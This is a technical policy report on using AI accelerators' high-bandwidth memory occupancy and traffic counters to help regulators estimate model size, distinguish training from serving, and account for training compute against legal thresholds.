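# High-bandwidth memory traffic and occupancy as signals of model size and training

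## Why a regulator might read an AI chip's memory

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that AI work consists of. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and holds the data it is working on. A meter on the chip could record memory occupancy, which is the number of bytes in use at a given moment, and memory traffic, which is the number of bytes the chip reads from and writes to HBM over a period. A regulator might be able to use these readings to infer roughly what a company's chips are doing, and in particular whether they are training a large model, without seeing the company's code or data.

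Nvidia's H100, which much of the policy literature uses as its standard unit for counting chips, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move about 3.35 terabytes of data a second to and from it. The newer B200 has about 180 gigabytes and moves about 8 terabytes a second. Either chip could read its whole memory in less than 25 milliseconds. An H100 that moved data at full speed for an hour would generate about 12 petabytes of traffic, but its occupancy could never exceed 80 gigabytes. Occupancy is the amount of data in memory at one moment, while traffic is the amount moved over a period, so the two readings can differ enormously in size and need not rise and fall together.

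### How a model trains and answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed sequence of calculations that uses them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it calculates the probability of every possible next token.

Training sets a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model, layer by layer, and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to shift the parameters a little to lower the loss.

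Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text, which the developer scores and then trains it on. A reinforcement learning run therefore contains long stretches that look like ordinary use.

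Ordinary use of a finished model to answer requests is called serving, or inference, and has two phases. In the prompt-reading phase ("prefill"), the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode step is a pass through the model that adds one token to every request in the batch. Serving has no backward pass or update, so it reads the parameters repeatedly without changing them, whereas training keeps overwriting them. That difference is much of the reason to hope that a memory meter could tell training from serving.

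Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can therefore mean its total number of parameters, all of which must be held in memory somewhere, or the much smaller number of active parameters used to process any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

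### What the rules count

Most legal thresholds for advanced AI are set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, gives the usual reason: new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that take a great deal of compute to train.

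A short formula connects training compute to model size:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass computes gradients for both the parameters and the data flowing between layers, and each set of gradients takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which adds 4 more. Updating the parameters adds very little, because it happens once per batch and a batch may hold millions of tokens. The formula omits the calculations that relate tokens to one another, so it underestimates compute when the texts are very long.

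Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Using the total of 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. A regulator who estimates N from memory occupancy could easily make this error, because memory has to hold all the parameters.

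The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than that. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues translate the threshold into about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. With the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the figure is closer to 40,000 for the same duration and percentage of peak.

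State legislatures have since adopted the same number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois passed its own frontier-AI law in 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission considers the number of parameters, among other criteria, when deciding whether to put other models in the same class. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills.

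The law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the state laws count compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a model whose pretraining run stayed below the threshold can cross it later. A monitor therefore has to add up several runs, perhaps months apart and on different chips, and know that they all trained the same model.

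The compute threshold itself is in dispute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also argued that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people assume, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A few days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷.

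Both figures could be right, since McCandlish spoke only for Anthropic and believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But they differ by more than a factor of ten, and outsiders have no good way to check them because developers normally keep their training compute secret. This is probably the best argument for measuring at the chip. A lower threshold would make measuring harder, though, because at 10²⁵ the cluster in Heim and colleagues' example shrinks to 6,000 chips, and many more companies own or rent that many.

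### Three separate questions

A regulator might read an AI chip's memory to learn how many parameters a model has, whether training is under way, or how much training compute a developer has spent. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a company can serve an enormous model for a year without training anything, or train a small model for so long that its total training compute passes a threshold.

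Occupancy bears most directly on the parameter count, since the parameters have to be stored somewhere. But the number of bytes per parameter varies, and training also keeps much else in memory. Traffic has more to do with activity. Its pattern over time may differ between training and serving, and its total grows with the amount of work done. To estimate training compute from traffic, a regulator also needs the arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves and varies widely between workloads. The alternative is the 6 × N × D formula, but it requires the number of training tokens, which a regulator can't get from occupancy.

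### What researchers have proposed

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could check two properties of a customer's work using data they mostly already have. Workload classification identifies the type of work, such as large-scale training or serving, and compute accounting estimates the quantity of compute. The simplest form of accounting multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours billed, which gives an upper limit on what the customer could have done. A closer estimate needs measurements from the hardware. Heim and colleagues list counts of operations, traffic between chips, and the flow of data to and from the accelerator's memory. A provider can record this memory traffic over time and use it to help estimate the number of operations.

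Heim and colleagues expect such measurements to work best in combination, and memory traffic does seem to be a weak signal on its own. In their table of observable signals, heavy use of memory bandwidth indicates large AI workloads in general. The signal that distinguishes training from serving is how busy the processor cores are, which is fairly constant in training and variable in serving. Existing tools can collect both signals, although not easily when a customer rents a bare machine and controls all the software on it. A customer could also alter a workload to change its readings, but Heim and colleagues expect that to make the workload much less efficient.

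The same table contains a more direct test. Training has to change the parameters, so a monitor could watch for writes to the memory that stores them. Heim and colleagues rate this test as hard to evade but not currently possible.

AI chips already have counters for arithmetic operations, and an operation count is closer than a memory reading to what the law measures. But the same number of operations can come from training a small model on a lot of text, training a large one on less, or serving either of them to the public. Memory readings may help a regulator tell these cases apart, and they give a second figure to compare with the operation count. Researchers have already tried to detect training from such readings, with results good enough to take the idea seriously.

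Parties who distrust each other can use these readings only if the readings are trustworthy. AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use for debugging and which can count memory accesses, but the chip's user can reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure meters that the user can neither alter nor reset except under agreed conditions. The paper, which draws on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists the volume of memory transfers first among the things to count. The chip would sign each reading with a private key that never leaves it, and a regulator could use the matching public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip.

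Both their list and Heim and colleagues' table cover traffic but not occupancy. Inferring a model's size from how full the memory is has received less attention, even though that measurement is easier to understand.

Other proposals do not involve reading the chip's memory. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its workloads, listing the type and GPU-hours of each, with audits to catch false entries. The approaches could be combined. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they are running and that automated classification then check the declarations, where a modest signal could still be useful. All of these schemes concern how a chip is used, whereas limits on rated memory bandwidth, such as those in export rules, restrict which chips a company may sell abroad and involve no measurement once the chips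 are running.

It is still unclear how much a monitor would need to see. O'Gara and colleagues think performance counters might be enough to classify workloads, but they say a monitor might also have to inspect the contents of an application's memory. That would put the developer's secrets at greater risk and give attackers more targets. A large training run also occupies thousands of chips, so a trustworthy reading from one chip may not reveal much about the whole run.

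## What today's memory counters measure

Data-center engineers routinely monitor the memory of AI chips, mostly to find jobs that waste expensive hardware. Their tools report four quantities with easily confused names.

Reserved memory is the HBM that a program has claimed, whether or not it holds anything useful. Live memory is the part that holds data the program still needs. Both are amounts in bytes at a given moment, so "occupancy" could mean either. Activity is the share of time the memory spends reading or writing. Traffic is the number of bytes it moves over a period.

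Suppose an H100 runs a serving program that has reserved 72 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory and loaded a 16-gigabyte model. At night, with no requests coming in, reserved memory is 72 gigabytes, live memory is 16, and activity and traffic are both zero. When requests arrive in the morning, the chip reads the model's parameters repeatedly. Activity might climb to 70% and traffic to more than 2 terabytes a second, while reserved memory stays at 72 gigabytes.

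### Which counter gives which reading

The most basic source on Nvidia chips is NVML, the company's management library, which comes with the driver. Its "memory used" figure is reserved memory in bytes. Its "memory utilization" figure measures activity, not the share of capacity in use. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which the chip was reading or writing its memory, with a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. By that definition, a chip that moves a little data continuously could score as high as one that moves a lot. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train models, reports the same number through a function called "memory_usage". Only the description in PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory_usage* makes clear that the result is a share of time.

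Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a separate monitoring tool, has a more precise activity reading called "DRAM active", which is the fraction of clock cycles in which data moves to or from the chip's memory. (HBM is a type of DRAM.) Nvidia's *Profiling* describes the reading as an average over an interval of one second by default and a tenth of a second at the shortest.

A developer can measure bytes directly with Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for studying individual kernels. A kernel is a small program that the chip runs as a unit, such as one matrix multiplication. *Profiling device memory bandwidth utilization*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, lists the counters for bytes read and bytes written. The developer who started the thread had mistakenly been looking at counters for the host computer's memory.

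AMD's chips also have traffic counters. *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists a counter for read requests to HBM. Each request is for 32 or 64 bytes, so a million requests could be anywhere from 32 to 64 megabytes. Two derived figures, FetchSize and WriteSize, avoid this ambiguity by giving kilobytes. The activity reading, MemUnitBusy, includes time when the memory unit is stalled. AMD cautions that it is still validating these counters.

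Google's tool for its TPUs covers less. Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI* lists eleven supported metrics, including HBM usage but not memory traffic. One sample output in the guide shows four chips with a duty cycle of 100% while their matrix units run at about 15% utilization, so a metric that measures only the share of time a chip is active can overstate how heavily it is used. The tool gets its figures from a software library that the workload itself uses, so a regulator would have to trust that library.

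| Counter | Unit | Kind of reading |
|---|---|---|
| NVML "memory used" | bytes | reserved memory |
| NVML "memory utilization" | % of time | activity |
| DCGM "DRAM active" | fraction of cycles | activity |
| Nsight Compute `dram__bytes_read`, `dram__bytes_write` | bytes | traffic |
| AMD FetchSize, WriteSize | kilobytes | traffic |
| AMD MemUnitBusy | % of time | activity |
| TPU HBM usage | gibibytes | occupancy, as the runtime library counts it |

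None of these counters gives live memory. The term "reserved" can also cause confusion because it has a second meaning in Nvidia's monitoring service. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* uses it for memory that the system holds back for the driver and for bookkeeping, and subtracts that amount from total memory before calculating the percentage used. The service already collects used memory, memory utilization and DRAM active from the machines that customers enroll, so a regulator would be asking for a familiar kind of data.

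### From activity to bytes

DRAM active can be turned into an estimate of traffic by multiplying it by the chip's peak memory bandwidth:

traffic per second ≈ DRAM active × peak bandwidth

An H100's memory bandwidth peaks at 3.35 terabytes a second, so if DRAM active is 0.5, the chip moves 0.5 × 3.35 ≈ 1.7 terabytes a second, or about 6 petabytes an hour.

The peak in that formula is theoretical. According to Nvidia, the highest DRAM active value a program can reach in practice is about 0.8. A saturated H100 therefore moves about 2.7 terabytes a second, or about 10 petabytes an hour rather than the 12 its rated speed implies. A reading of 0.5 means the chip is using more than 60% of the bandwidth it could achieve.

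The conversion assumes that the memory runs at its rated clock speed. If heat or a power limit slowed the clock by 10%, a reading of 0.5 would mean 1.5 terabytes a second instead of 1.7. Clock changes can distort readings that count cycles. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared two such readings for the processor cores with Nsight Compute's figures and found average differences of about 28 and 9 percentage points. Correcting for the clock cut these to about 2 and 1. They did not test the memory reading. The memory clock is probably steadier than the processor clock, but a monitor could easily record the memory clock too.

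DRAM active also combines reads and writes, which hides the extra writes that could help a regulator tell training from serving. The Nsight Compute and AMD counters report reads and writes separately.

Even a perfect traffic counter would miss much of the data that the processor uses. AI chips have a small, fast cache on the processor (50 megabytes on an H100), and data found there doesn't have to come from HBM. Nvidia's documentation gives an extreme case in which a test program ran an A100, the H100's predecessor, at about 250 trillion operations a second. The chip's matrix units were active about 93% of the time, while DRAM active stayed at 0.000. A large model can't behave like this because its parameters are far too big for the cache. But two programs that train the same model can generate different amounts of traffic if one makes better use of the cache.

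### Why "memory used" reflects software settings

Requesting memory from the driver is slow, and a training program needs and discards blocks of memory thousands of times a minute. PyTorch therefore has a caching allocator, which keeps freed blocks for reuse instead of returning them to the driver. The driver still counts those blocks as used, so "memory used" tends to climb to the highest level the program has needed and stay there, even if the amount of memory holding live data rises and falls with every training step.

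PyTorch can report live and reserved memory separately, but only from inside the program. An outside monitor measures the reserved figure, which gives some information about peak live memory but doesn't show how live memory rises and falls. That pattern would be a much better clue to what the program is doing.

Other frameworks reserve a fixed share of GPU memory when they start. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, reserves 75% by default when a program runs its first operation. That is 60 gigabytes on an H100, even if the program only adds two numbers. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, reserves about 90%. It loads the model, sets aside working space, and uses the rest for the key-value cache, which stores data about earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them. Users can change both percentages.

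This makes it hard to infer a model's size from memory use. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes and one with 30 billion takes up 60. Both would show about 72 gigabytes used when served through vLLM on an H100 with the default setting, so the reading can't distinguish them, though it does limit how much the chip could be holding.

So a reading near 60 or 72 gigabytes on an H100 may depend more on which framework is running than on the model. A low reading is more informative, because a program cannot keep more data in HBM than it has allocated.

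### A month of readings from a supercomputer

The largest of these data sets comes from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that serves thousands of scientists. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin et al., 2026) analyzes 75,703 jobs that ran there in March 2025. Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes with four A100s each. Most of the A100s have 40 gigabytes of HBM each, and the rest, in 256 nodes, have 80. The researchers took DCGM readings every 10 seconds and excluded jobs that lasted less than three minutes or hardly used the GPUs.

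Scientists who need a lot of memory can specifically request the 80-gigabyte chips, and they did so for 2,947 jobs. In 55% of these jobs, memory use peaked at half the capacity or less, so they would probably have fit on the smaller chip. Peak use was below 20% of capacity in 12% of the jobs and at least 80% in another 20%. Sampling every 10 seconds can miss short spikes, as Cankur and colleagues point out, so some true peaks were higher.

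The amount of memory a customer requests is therefore a poor guide to how much the customer uses. A cloud company always knows which chips it has rented out, so its easiest estimate of scale is the number of chips multiplied by 80 gigabytes. For most of these jobs, that estimate would have been at least twice the peak reading. The number of chips can also mislead. Perlmutter assigns whole nodes, and 12% of the jobs that received four GPUs never used three of them.

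The peaks are readings of "memory used", so live data could have been lower still. Some of the 17% of jobs that peaked above 90% of capacity may have needed that much memory, while others may just have run software that claims nearly all of it at the start, and the counter can't distinguish between them.

Cankur and colleagues also classified 81% of all jobs as memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limits them more than arithmetic speed. They estimated each job's arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) from the activity readings and compared it with the chip's balance point, the intensity at which memory and arithmetic are equally limiting. For an A100 doing 64-bit arithmetic, the balance point is roughly 5 or 6 operations per byte.

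I would not carry the 81% over to AI.

The headline figure counts only 64-bit operations, which are common in scientific simulation and rare in AI training. A job training a language model in 16-bit arithmetic would perform almost no 64-bit operations, so its calculated intensity would be close to zero and the method would label it memory-bound no matter how heavily it used the matrix units. Cankur and colleagues found similar proportions when they repeated the calculation for other kinds of arithmetic, but they still counted only one kind at a time, so the same problem applies.

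Perlmutter's mix of work also differs from an AI company's. The largest group, 44% of jobs, used only the 64-bit units. Machine learning makes up a larger share of GPU time than of jobs. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur's 2026 dissertation on the same machine, reports that it accounts for more GPU-hours than other work. Even so, a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has strong reasons to fill its chips, and its peaks are probably much closer to capacity than a typical scientist's.

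Across jobs, average memory used had no strong correlation (0.7 or above) with any other counter in the study, including DRAM active. These two readings provide largely separate information, so recording both is more informative than recording either alone.

### What measurement costs

The simple readings add almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine NVML counters, and report that reading the counters once a second did not measurably slow the work. The nine include memory used and memory utilization, and every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), who work at Nvidia, report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that DCGM's hardware counters also add no run-time overhead.

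Rahman and Tajdari report that detailed profiling with Nsight Compute adds 1,200% to 5,300% to run time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. They take the figure from work on Wave, a system that uses Nsight Compute to check the size of a model that a cloud company is serving. The code for that work, sept-usc's *Wave*, times inference with and without profiling on an H100 and two consumer chips.

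No company would accept such a slowdown on a production run, but most of it comes from how the profiler works. Nsight Compute examines kernels one at a time and often runs each one several times, because the hardware can't collect every counter in a single pass. A monitor that needed only the total bytes read and written would not have to do either.

Reading DCGM's profiling counters requires administrator rights, which a customer who rents a bare machine has. DCGM also competes with Nsight for the same hardware, so engineers routinely pause DCGM while they debug, which leaves blank values for every chip that the monitoring process covers. A regulator would have to expect innocent gaps in the record.

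### What a dedicated counter could supply

Bytes read and bytes written would be the easiest readings to add to a secure meter like the one O'Gara and colleagues propose. All the data passes through the chip's memory controllers, which would only need to keep two running totals. A 64-bit total would overflow after about 64 days on an H100 running at full memory bandwidth, or after about 11 years if it counted 64-byte blocks instead of bytes.

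Nvidia's chips may already do most of this. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered metrics that the chip calculates from continuously running counters. Wassermann and colleagues note that these metrics miss no short bursts, and they saw no interference with other profiling tools. But Nvidia does not expose the raw totals, so users get only averages between two samples at least a tenth of a second apart. For traffic, what is missing is probably access to the totals and protection against tampering.

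Hardware totals would also help check the figures developers report from their own software, which can be wrong by honest mistake. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported using 54% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, while the hardware counters showed 26%. The software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design.

Reserved memory would be easy to record but harder to secure, because the figure normally comes from the driver, which is software. A chip could instead count the pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) that its address tables assign to programs. Researchers have also tested a way to check how much memory is free without trusting any counter.

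Live memory is the hardest of the four to measure, because the chip cannot determine whether a program will need a piece of data again. It could approximate live memory by marking each page that a program touches during some window, as ordinary processors do to help choose which pages to move to disk. With 2-megabyte pages, an 80-gigabyte chip would need about 40,000 marks, or 5 kilobytes of storage. The window would have to last at least one training step to catch data that the program uses only once per step. The count would leave out the empty space that JAX or vLLM reserves at startup, until the program began to fill it.

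## What training and serving keep in memory

A regulator with a trustworthy counter for live memory would still need to know whether the chip is training or serving a model to convert bytes into a number of parameters. Serving usually takes 2 bytes per parameter or less, plus the key-value cache. Training has traditionally taken 16 bytes per parameter, plus activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass.

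Large models rarely fit on one chip, so developers split the data they keep in memory across a group of chips. An estimate of model size should therefore use the total for a replica, which is one complete copy of the model's parameters.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) set out the method engineers still use to count the memory that training takes. It assumes mixed-precision training with Adam, for years the most common optimizer for language models. The chip runs the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and are fast to multiply, then updates the weights with 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each.

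| Model state | Bytes per parameter | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Adam uses the two averages to set the step for each parameter. It moves the parameter according to the average of its recent gradients, and takes smaller steps where the gradients have been large or erratic.

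Training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because the optimizer's steps are tiny. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers now use, has a precision of roughly 1 part in 256. If a weight equals 1 and the optimizer adds 0.0001, the result in BF16 rounds back to 1. The 32-bit copy is precise enough for such steps to add up. After each update, the program rounds the copy to 16 bits to get the weights for the next forward pass.

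Two H100s can hold the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the full model states take 1,120 gigabytes and need 14 H100s. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) gives the same total. Rajbhandari and colleagues' example was GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its weights take 3 gigabytes, but engineers could not train it on a single 32-gigabyte GPU because the model states alone take at least 24 gigabytes.

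The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention, and programs reach it in different ways. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also starts from 16 bytes, but divides them among four 32-bit items of 4 bytes each: the weights, the gradients and the two averages. It leaves out the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which would bring the total to 18. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) puts the model states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-7B at 112 gigabytes, which is 16 bytes per parameter. But its text describes Adam's averages as 16-bit numbers, which would make the total 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 gigabytes. If published accounts can be this inconsistent, a regulator would want a developer to declare the format of every item and not just a total.

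### Activations depend on the text as well as the model

To calculate gradients, the backward pass needs many of the numbers that the forward pass produced on the way to its predictions. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived how much memory these activations take in one layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models:

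bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

- s is the sequence length, the number of tokens in each text.
- b is the microbatch size, the number of texts the chips process at once.
- h is the hidden size, the number of values with which the model represents each token between layers.
- a is the number of attention heads. Attention is the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, and each head makes its own set of comparisons.

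Korthikanti and colleagues derived the formula by listing everything a layer must store, at 2 bytes per number. The attention block stores its inputs and a few arrays of the same shape, which take 11sbh bytes. The small network that follows widens each token's representation to 4h values and narrows it again, and it stores 19sbh bytes. Two normalization steps store another 4sbh, which brings the total to 34sbh and gives the 34 in the formula.

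The other term comes from comparing tokens. Each head scores every token against every other, which makes s × s scores per text. The layer stores these scores, a copy with some randomly set to zero (a technique called dropout), and a record of which ones it zeroed. That takes 5 bytes per score, or 5as²b in all. Dividing by sbh gives 5as/h.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, with 96 attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 12,288. When it trains on one text of 2,048 tokens, each layer stores about 114 bytes of activations for each of the 2,048 × 12,288 hidden values. That is about 2.87 gigabytes per layer, or 275 gigabytes across all 96 layers. The model states (weights, gradients and optimizer states) take 2,800 gigabytes, so the activations for ten such texts processed at once would take about as much memory as the model states.

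Lengthening the texts from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens raises the memory the same model needs for each one from about 89 gigabytes to about 937. This is because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text length.

That last figure is out of date for most current training. *BitSparse* (2026) notes that attention code no longer has to hold all the scores at once, so its peak memory grows only in proportion to text length. Without the 5as/h term, a 2,048-token text takes about 82 gigabytes in GPT-3, or 40 megabytes per token. The constant 34 comes from GPT-3's layer design, and other designs have different constants. Developers can cut activation memory much further by discarding most activations and recalculating them in the backward pass.

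Activations grow with model size, but more slowly than the parameter count. Mehta puts the parameters of a standard transformer at about 12 × L × h², where L is the number of layers and h is the hidden size. For GPT-3's shape, that gives 174 billion. Activations per token, without the attention scores, are 34 × L × h. Doubling the hidden size therefore quadruples the parameters but only doubles the activations. At the same parameter count, a deep, narrow model stores more activations per token than a shallow, wide one.

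### A measured training run

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, who developed FlashOptim at the software company Databricks, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They recorded peak memory of 175 gibibytes, or about 188 gigabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, model states take up about 128 gigabytes. The remaining 60 or so must be activations and temporary data.

Repeating the run with FlashOptim, which compresses the model states to 7 bytes per parameter or less, lowered the peak to about 121 gigabytes. A monitor that divided each peak by 16 would estimate 12 billion parameters for the ordinary run and 7.6 billion for the compressed one. The second estimate is closer to the true size only because two errors cancel. Dividing by 16 assumes too many bytes per parameter, which lowers the estimate, and counting the activations as model states raises it.

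Temporary data is harder to predict. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that programs often copy all the gradients into one continuous block before sending them between chips, because large messages travel more efficiently. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this block takes another 6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Memory also becomes fragmented as a program claims and frees pieces of different sizes. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training run out of memory with more than 30% still free, because no single free block was large enough.

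Engineers allow for this when they plan a run. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) treats a configuration as comfortable only if its estimated use is at most 80% of the chip's memory, and warns that configurations with higher estimates may fail. *SignMuon* (2026) reports optimizer states separately from peak memory because the formula for optimizer states cannot predict the peak.

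The memory that scales with parameters is much more regular. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) describes two runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, one with an optimizer that keeps a running average and one without. The run without the average used 37.7 gigabytes per GPU. By simple arithmetic, the average should have added 13.1 gigabytes per GPU, and it added 13.9. A regulator who knew the training recipe could therefore trust the bytes-per-parameter figure fairly well, and most of the uncertainty would be in activations and temporary data.

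### Serving: weights and the key-value cache

A server has no gradients or optimizer states, and it can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. It needs the weights and the key-value cache. For every token it has read or written, each layer produces a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that let later tokens refer back to it. The cache holds both, and the amount per token is

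bytes per token = 2 × L × n × d × w

where L is the number of layers, n is the number of key-value heads in each layer, d is the size of each head and w is the number of bytes per value. The 2 covers one key and one value.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the size of the key-value cache for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 16-bit storage, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, more than half of an H100's memory.

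A 70-billion-parameter model's weights take 140 gigabytes, while its model states in training take 1,120 gigabytes. A server would fill the 980-gigabyte difference by caching about 3 million tokens, which could come from 300 users with 10,000 tokens each or 23 users with documents of about 130,000 tokens each. An occupancy of 1,120 gigabytes is therefore as consistent with a busy server as with a training run.

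The size of the cache says little about the size of the model:

| Model | Parameters | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 819 KB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 66 KB |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 516 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 0.9 KB |

The two larger Llama figures and the one for Llama-2-13B follow from Singh's formula. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the one for Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

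The differences come from how each model's attention is designed. Llama-2-13B stores a separate key and value for each of its 40 attention heads, while in Llama-3-70B each group of eight heads shares one pair. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one short list of numbers. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the other layers keep a fixed amount of data for each conversation, regardless of its length.

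DeepSeek has shrunk the cache the most. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers share cached data and store it in about 4 bits per value, so the part of the cache that grows with the conversation takes 890 bytes per token. The model also keeps a small cache of the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow. At 890 bytes per token, 3 million tokens fit in 2.7 gigabytes, and filling 980 gigabytes would take about 1.1 billion tokens. Serving memory for a model like this is mostly weights, so occupancy is a better guide to the parameter count than it is for Llama-3-70B.

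A server can also allocate more cache than the tokens need. Early serving programs set aside space for the longest answer each request might produce, and Singh cites measurements in which 60% to 80% of the cache memory was wasted. Current programs allocate the cache in small blocks, usually of 16 tokens, which cuts the waste to less than 4%. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the server can store that part once for all of them.

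### How current recipes change the count

The 16-byte recipe dates from 2019, and developers have since found ways to shrink nearly every item in it.

Adam's two running averages take half of the 16 bytes per parameter, so they are the obvious place to save memory. Researchers showed in 2022 that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for these averages if the program stores a separate scale for each small group of values. That cuts the averages from 8 bytes to 2 and the total from 16 to 10.

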